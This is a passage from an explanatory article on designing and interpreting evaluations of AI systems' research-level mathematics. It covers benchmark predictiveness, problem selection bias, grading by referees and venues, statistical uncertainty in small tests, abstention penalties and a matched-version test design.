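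The scores also predicted which model would do best. Astra had the highest FrontierMath Tier 4 score in the table below, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that it set a record on an index of mathematics benchmarks. It was then the only one of five models to solve any of Bloom's problems.

The scores were much less useful for predicting when this would happen. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on the original Tier 4. By June, it reported a score of 88% for Claude Fable 5 on the corrected version, but Fable 5 still solved none of the 68 Erdős problems.

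Epoch AI's formula for benchmark scores shows how steady progress could look like this. If two benchmarks are equally steep, a model's odds of success on the harder one are always the same fraction of its odds on the easier one. Astra's 98% on Tier 4 is odds of 49 to 1 in favour, and its two Erdős problems out of 68 are odds of 33 to 1 against. The fraction is therefore about 1/1,600. Applying it to the older models gives:

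| Model | Tier 4 score | Expected Erdős solutions | Actual solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 75% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0.3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 2 (used to set the fraction) | 2 |

By this calculation, a model would need eleven times Astra's odds to solve a quarter of the problems. Astra's odds on Tier 4 were about 16 times those of GPT-5.5, and another improvement of that size would raise a 3% score to more than 25%.

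This calculation is only an illustration, because the two benchmarks may not be equally steep and one more mistake on Tier 4 would have roughly halved Astra's odds. More importantly, nobody could have done it before September, because it requires a model that has solved at least one of the harder problems. Until then, the scores could show that models were improving but not how far they were from solving those problems.

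Even the first results on open problems poorly predicted the results of the following weeks. Epoch AI concluded on 1 September that AI breakthroughs on problems like Bloom's were "real but still fairly uncommon". That fairly described Astra on a $300 budget, but OpenAI's release came five weeks later. In August, METR had judged in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that AI was probably speeding up discovery in mathematics, but that this was hard to benchmark.

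Many mathematicians were astonished. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had considered the zeta function result "complete science fiction", and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes even the firmest sceptics as shocked. Their surprise is only weak evidence that the benchmarks failed, since some of them may not have followed the scores. But the change was very fast. In December, djbinder wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months.

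The use of AI in real work provided some evidence from outside benchmarks. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in August, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. The increase may partly reflect more open disclosure.

Short-answer scores predicted the direction of progress and probably which model would lead, but not when the progress would come or how large it would be. They did so even though the questions tested few of the abilities on OpenAI's list. However, this is only one episode in one field, and models were improving at almost everything at the time, so many other benchmarks would have shown the same upward trend.

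### The limits of open problems

Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, and sometimes its difficulty remains unclear afterwards. Bloom used to criticise the use of his whole Erdős problems site as a benchmark. Many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Choosing 68 problems reduces the variation in difficulty, but Bloom calls the choice personal and subjective. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum), so one new idea might solve several of them.

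Some problems may have no solution in the form the test requires. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that this is true of 10–40% of its problems. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this difficulty by accepting disproofs, although a conjecture could be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms.

Results on First Proof are easier to interpret because each problem has a known, fairly short proof. Astra solved seven of the ten in October, so its 3% on Bloom's problems is weak evidence of how often it could prove the lemmas mathematicians need day to day.

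A score near zero also gives little information. With 68 problems, a score of zero is compatible with any true success rate up to about 4%, and Astra's score of two is compatible with any rate from about 0.4% to 10%. If Epoch AI had run each model only once, the gap between Astra and the other four models could easily have been luck. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, which is much better evidence that it had a new ability.

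Part of the difficulty may come from having to write the proof in Lean within the budget. The benchmark also gives no credit for partial progress, such as a proof that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, even though a mathematician might stop working on the conjecture after proving that.

Finally, a solved problem soon stops being a useful test item because its solution can enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI plans to remove such problems and compare all models on the rest. If it removed the 17 that were solved by late October, 51 would remain. The two that Astra solved would be among those removed, so its score would fall to zero, the same as the models it had beaten. A future model that solved two of the 51 would score 4%, close to Astra's original 3%, even though the remaining problems are probably harder.

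## Designing an evaluation of research-level work

Evaluators of research ability have to decide where the problems come from, how much of the framing to supply, what tools and time to allow, who runs the test, who grades it and what to publish. In most of these decisions, making the test more realistic makes the result less certain, so the best choice depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

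### Where the problems come from

Answers to solved problems can leak, and answers to unsolved ones are hard to check, as Abram points out. Each source of problems handles this differently:

| Source | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' unpublished proofs or experiments | Someone knows the answer, but nobody can look it up | Experts have to supply new ones for every test |
| Problems built around a planted answer | The answer is certain, and the evaluator can adjust the difficulty | The planted problem may be tidier than real research |
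| Altered versions of published papers | Papers are plentiful and cheap | The system may recognise the original, and the paper may contain real mistakes |
| Unsolved problems | There is no answer to leak, and a solution is itself research | Nobody knows how hard they are |

Abram favours problems whose difficulty the evaluator can raise gradually, because a curve that shows where a system starts to fail is more informative than a single score. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* gives the example of MirrorCode, in which an AI system has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but whose code it can't read. The programs could in principle range from about ten lines of code to tens of millions. Difficulty is harder to control in research mathematics, since a longer theorem isn't necessarily harder.

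Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, also advises trying out a few hard tasks before building the rest. A large test can take six months to prepare, and models may have mastered it by then.

### Keeping only problems that current models fail

Evaluators often discard problems that current models can solve, so that the test stays useful for longer. This biases the results, partly because models fail some problems by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 problems. The evaluator runs it once and keeps the 20 problems it fails. If the evaluator runs the same model again, it will solve about ten of them. This looks like an improvement from 0% to 50%, although the model hasn't changed.

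The bias also affects some models more than others. Suppose that models A and B can each reliably solve 60 problems out of 100, and that 40 of those problems are solved by both. If the evaluator uses model A to screen out the problems it can solve, 40 remain. Model B can solve 20 of those, so it scores 50% and model A scores zero, although both would score 60% on the full set.

Something like this may have affected First Proof's June results. Abouzaid and colleagues screened the problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in Momus. The other three systems relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but the screening used only weaker versions of it. Momus passed one problem, while the others passed five or six. Technical trouble explains some of the gap, but Momus was also the only system whose main model had already failed all ten problems during screening.

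A simple correction is to count the discarded problems as solved. The June screening removed two, so ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's score would rise from 5 out of 10 to 7 out of 12, or 58%. But this can't correct for problems that contributors never submitted because they seemed too easy. An evaluator who wants to know how often a system can solve ordinary research problems should choose some at random and keep them even if current models can already solve them.

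### Framing, tools and time

The wording of a task can give away part of the answer. Abram suggests planting an error in a paper and asking a system to find it. A system told that the paper contains an error only has to locate it. If the evaluator asks only for a review, the system also has to judge whether anything is wrong, as a real reviewer does.

The realistic version is harder to mark because a system may find a real mistake that the evaluator didn't plant, and marking software would treat it as a false alarm. An expert therefore has to read every unexpected finding. In mathematics, too, precise wording reduces this kind of grading work, but it also leaves less for the solver to work out.

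Researchers use search engines and software, so a realistic test should allow them. Allowing web search is fairly safe when the problems are unpublished, and three of the five systems in First Proof's October test could use it. If the problems are published, the evaluator has to restrict searching, for example to an offline library like the one in FrontierMath Erdős.

The time limit partly determines the score. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that experiments with longer thinking tend to show logarithmic gains at best, so each doubling of the thinking budget adds about the same amount. First Proof limited time to 24 hours but did not limit spending. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost at most $16 per problem, while ProofCouncil cost $951 on problem 4 and still failed.

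In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retried the June problems in September with a new harness, Ansatz. Ansatz solved eight within a limit of about six hours per problem, according to its own model-based checker. When the researchers lifted the limit, it also produced a solution to problem 4, on which no system had made real progress in June. If experts confirm that solution, a six-hour test and an open-ended one would give different results for the same system.

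An evaluator could save each system's best answer after it has spent $10, $100 and $1,000, and report all three scores. Referees could limit the extra grading by reading the final answer first and going back to the earlier ones only if it passes.

### Running and grading the test

Organisers who run the systems themselves can vouch that nobody helped. First Proof started a new cloud computer for each system and collected its logs. It also asked contributors not to work for AI companies between March and September. However, it tested only publicly available models, which excluded the unreleased ones that have produced many of the most striking results.

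Developers can test their own unreleased systems, but they may also choose a generous standard. Jiang and colleagues count ten passes for Ansatz on the June problems: the nine solutions that its checker accepted and a partial answer to problem 3. First Proof's referees had passed a different partial answer to that problem, but no referee read Ansatz's.

A system should not grade itself. In one version of Ansatz, the agents that wrote the intermediate results also reviewed them, and they rejected only three of 831. A separate reviewer using the same model then examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The sample wasn't random, so the rejection rate of about 10% is not a reliable estimate of the overall error rate, but the rejections show that self-review missed many flaws.

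Human referees agreed surprisingly well in June. Jiang and colleagues list all 100 of the referees' recommendations on the 39 solutions. On 30 solutions, every referee chose the same one of the four verdicts. On the other nine, the referees disagreed only once about whether a solution should pass. They could ask one another mathematical questions, which may have brought their views closer, and they might all have missed the same error. Still, an evaluator who needs only a pass or a fail could probably use two referees for each solution and add a third when those two disagree.

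Referees should also grade some human solutions without knowing which ones they are, to provide the comparison that the June test lacked.

### What to publish

First Proof published its problems, solutions, referee reports, costs and logs. This lets others check its conclusions, but the problems can't serve as a clean test of later models, which may have trained on them. A private test can be reused, but its errors may go unnoticed for longer.

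Publishing contributors' expectations in advance makes it harder to call a problem easy only after a system has solved it. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who set problem 8 in June, predicted that a sufficiently advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and constructing the map it required. They gave it a 40–50% chance of clearly proving that the map worked, and no system passed.

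Contributors can misjudge how hard a problem is. Those who wrote problem 1 took several days to find their example, but a referee thought that an expert who knew certain papers could have solved the problem in a few hours.

### Grading through journals, conferences and prizes

An evaluator could submit AI work to venues where people already judge each other's work, instead of recruiting referees. Epoch AI proposed this in May 2026, basing the idea on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. It suggested testing whether AI could win a best-paper award at a machine learning conference, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest.

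These institutions are attractive because they have developed their standards over decades and have plenty of human work for comparison. They also judge whether a result is interesting.

The most serious objection is that reviewers already have too much to read. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200–1,600 for 2027, and STOC's *Submissions* publicly lists 1,665. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. An evaluator who submitted dozens of AI papers would add to reviewers' work for the sake of an experiment.

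Conferences have also adopted rules that would prevent a clean test. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all authors to be human and limits each person to five submissions. Submissions are not anonymous, so reviewers can't compare AI and human work blind. An author must also record a 20–30 minute talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Acceptance would therefore depend partly on how well a person understood and explained the AI system's work.

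Other conferences have similar restrictions. ICLR allows up to 20 papers per author, but only one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field. AISTATS, another machine learning conference, does not accept AI systems as authors.

In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) proposes dividing theory submissions into tracks, partly because work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences. If a conference created a track for such work, an evaluator could submit a model's work there without presenting a human as the author. However, reviewers would know they were judging AI, and decisions would still be slow. STOC submissions were due on 2 November and decisions will come on 1 February, by which time the model being evaluated may be out of date.

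Ordinary peer review also misses serious errors, and it may no longer be the best review available. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they tried. They cite two earlier comparisons with opposite results, so the question is probably not settled.

An evaluation can instead use an institution's standards without adding to its workload, as First Proof did when its own referees gave journal-style verdicts. Similarly, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they set for human work. The best models scored 65% on average.

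### How much ten problems can show

A test of ten problems gives only a rough estimate of how many similar problems a system could solve. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. The simplest formula works badly here, since for nine passes out of ten it gives a range from 71% to 109%. Wilson's formula avoids impossible values. With *n* problems, an observed pass rate *p̂* and *z* = 1.96, the interval is:

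(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |

ProofCouncil passed nine of the October problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. Their intervals overlap so much that the totals are only weak evidence of which is better.

A paired comparison uses the data more efficiently because both systems attempted the same problems. Problems that both passed or both failed are no help in deciding which is better, so only the others count. From the results that Jiang and colleagues report, the October problems divide as follows:

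| | Astra passed | Astra failed |
|---|---|---|
| **ProofCouncil passed** | 6 | 3 |
| **ProofCouncil failed** | 1 | 0 |

If the systems were equally good, each of the four problems that separate them would be equally likely to favour either one. A split of 3 to 1 or more, in either direction, would then happen 62.5% of the time, so the result is quite compatible with no difference. A 6 to 0 split in either direction would happen about 3% of the time. With fewer than six such problems, even a completely one-sided split would have a probability above the usual 5% threshold.

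Running each problem several times shows whether a pass was reliable or lucky. It doesn't make up for a small set of problems. Suppose a system has a 90% chance on half of all such problems and a 50% chance on the rest, so its true average is 70%. The standard error, the typical distance between a test score and that average, depends on how the evaluator spends the attempts:

| Test | Attempts | Standard error |
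|---|---|---|
| 10 problems, once each | 10 | 14.5 points |
| 10 problems, five times each | 50 | 8.6 points |
| 50 problems, once each | 50 | 6.5 points |

Even unlimited runs on ten problems would leave an error of 6.3 points, because those ten may be easier or harder than average. Adding new problems therefore reduces the error more than repeating runs does, provided the evaluator can find them. But repeated runs take less work to grade because the referees already know the problem.

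### When a system should decline to answer

Mathematicians usually prefer no proof to a wrong one, and an evaluator can build this into the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and no answer earns 0. A system with probability *p* of being right can expect this score from answering:

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, the system should always answer. With *k* = 1, it should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with *k* = 9, only if it is more than 90% sure.

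In October, First Proof's correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, which roughly corresponds to *k* = 1. Siege, Anthropic's entry, withheld answers to problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10 and got zero for each. It solved three of the five problems it answered, so under a strict version of the rule it would have scored 3 − 2 = 1.

Whether Siege was right to hold back depends on its chance of answering each of the five correctly, which nobody knows. Answering them all would have lost it four points on average if that chance was 10%, and gained it two if it was 70%.

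Counting only passes gives systems no incentive to decline a problem, because a wrong proof scores the same as a blank. MerLean beats Siege on that count, four to three. With *k* = 1, MerLean would have scored 4 − 6 = −2 if it answered all ten problems, putting it behind Siege. An evaluator who wants systems to decline should therefore report the penalised score as prominently as the number solved, and tell the systems the rule in advance.

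The penalty also has to allow for grading errors. If a grader passes 20% of wrong proofs, then with *k* = 1 a wrong proof loses only 0.6 points on average. A model can then raise its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 37.5%, so a lenient grader encourages guessing.

### A test that varies the four abilities

Most tests change several things at once, so a low score doesn't show which ability a system lacks. A better design would give the same system several matched versions of each problem. The tile puzzle, with its packs of 6, 10 and 15, shows how this could work:

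| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Base | What is the largest total a customer cannot buy exactly? Prove it. *Hint: if six totals in a row are possible, so is every larger one.* |
| More dependent steps | The same question and hint, then: a second shop sells packs of that size and packs of 4. What is its largest impossible total? |
| Framework withheld | The base question without the hint |
| Wording left open | The base hint, with the question: *How many tiles can a customer not buy?* |

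The answer to the second shop's question is 83, but a solver who gets the first answer, 29, wrong will almost certainly get this one wrong too. The open question could mean either the largest impossible total or the number of impossible totals, which is 15. A good response answers both or states which reading it uses.

The fourth ability, producing an argument that survives expert scrutiny, doesn't need its own version. Graders can mark every response twice, once for its conclusion and once for its full argument. The difference shows how often a right answer comes with an argument that experts reject.

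First Proof's problem 3 shows what a base version could add in real research. No system connected the problem's question about bets to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which a base version would have named. If the systems had then proved the result, their difficulty would have been in finding the framework, whereas continued failure would have meant that at least part of the difficulty was in using it.

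The same design works for experiments. For the drug that made mice lose weight, the evaluator could provide the data in the base version and tell the system to account for how much each mouse ate. A longer version could require the system to correct faulty measurements first and use the corrected values in every later step. Another version could leave out the advice about food, and in the open version the evaluator could ask only whether the drug looks promising. The evaluator would need a team that had already run the follow-up experiment and kept the result private.

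Suppose an evaluator tests one system on 40 problems in all four versions, in separate sessions so that a hint in one can't help with another. The results might look like this:

| Version | Right conclusions | Accepted arguments | Passes lost from base | Passes gained | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 26 | – | – | – |
| More dependent steps | 27 | 20 | 9 | 3 | 15% |
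| Framework withheld | 22 | 16 | 12 | 2 | 1% |
| Wording left open | 28 | 23 | 6 | 3 | 51% |

The last column is the paired comparison from the previous section. The evaluator could fairly conclude that this system depends on being given the framework, but the losses from longer chains and open wording might be due to chance. In the base version, the referees rejected the arguments for six of the 32 right conclusions.

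A longer version may be harder because one of the added steps is difficult, rather than because errors build up. The evaluator can check this by also setting the added steps as separate problems. The abilities may also interact, since an early misreading does more damage in a long project. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight versions of each problem instead of four.

Even the simpler design requires about 405 referee reports. Forty problems in four versions produce 160 AI solutions, and 40 anonymous human solutions to the base versions bring the total to 200. Each solution needs two reports, and about five will need a third if referees disagree about a pass as rarely as they did in June. In June, 30 referees wrote 100 reports in two days. At that rate, the test would need about 120 referees to finish in two days.

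Software could reduce the number of referee reports by rejecting responses with wrong conclusions before a referee reads them. In the example, 39 of the 120 responses to precisely worded questions have wrong conclusions, so rejecting them would save 78 reports. This works only if the question doesn't reveal the conclusion, and four of the ten June problems included the statement to be proved.

A pilot with ten problems, one system and no human solutions would need about 81 reports, fewer than First Proof collected in June. It could detect only a very large effect, such as a system failing six problems it had passed, and passing no new ones, when the framework is withheld. But it would show whether experts can write matched versions before anyone recruits 120 referees.
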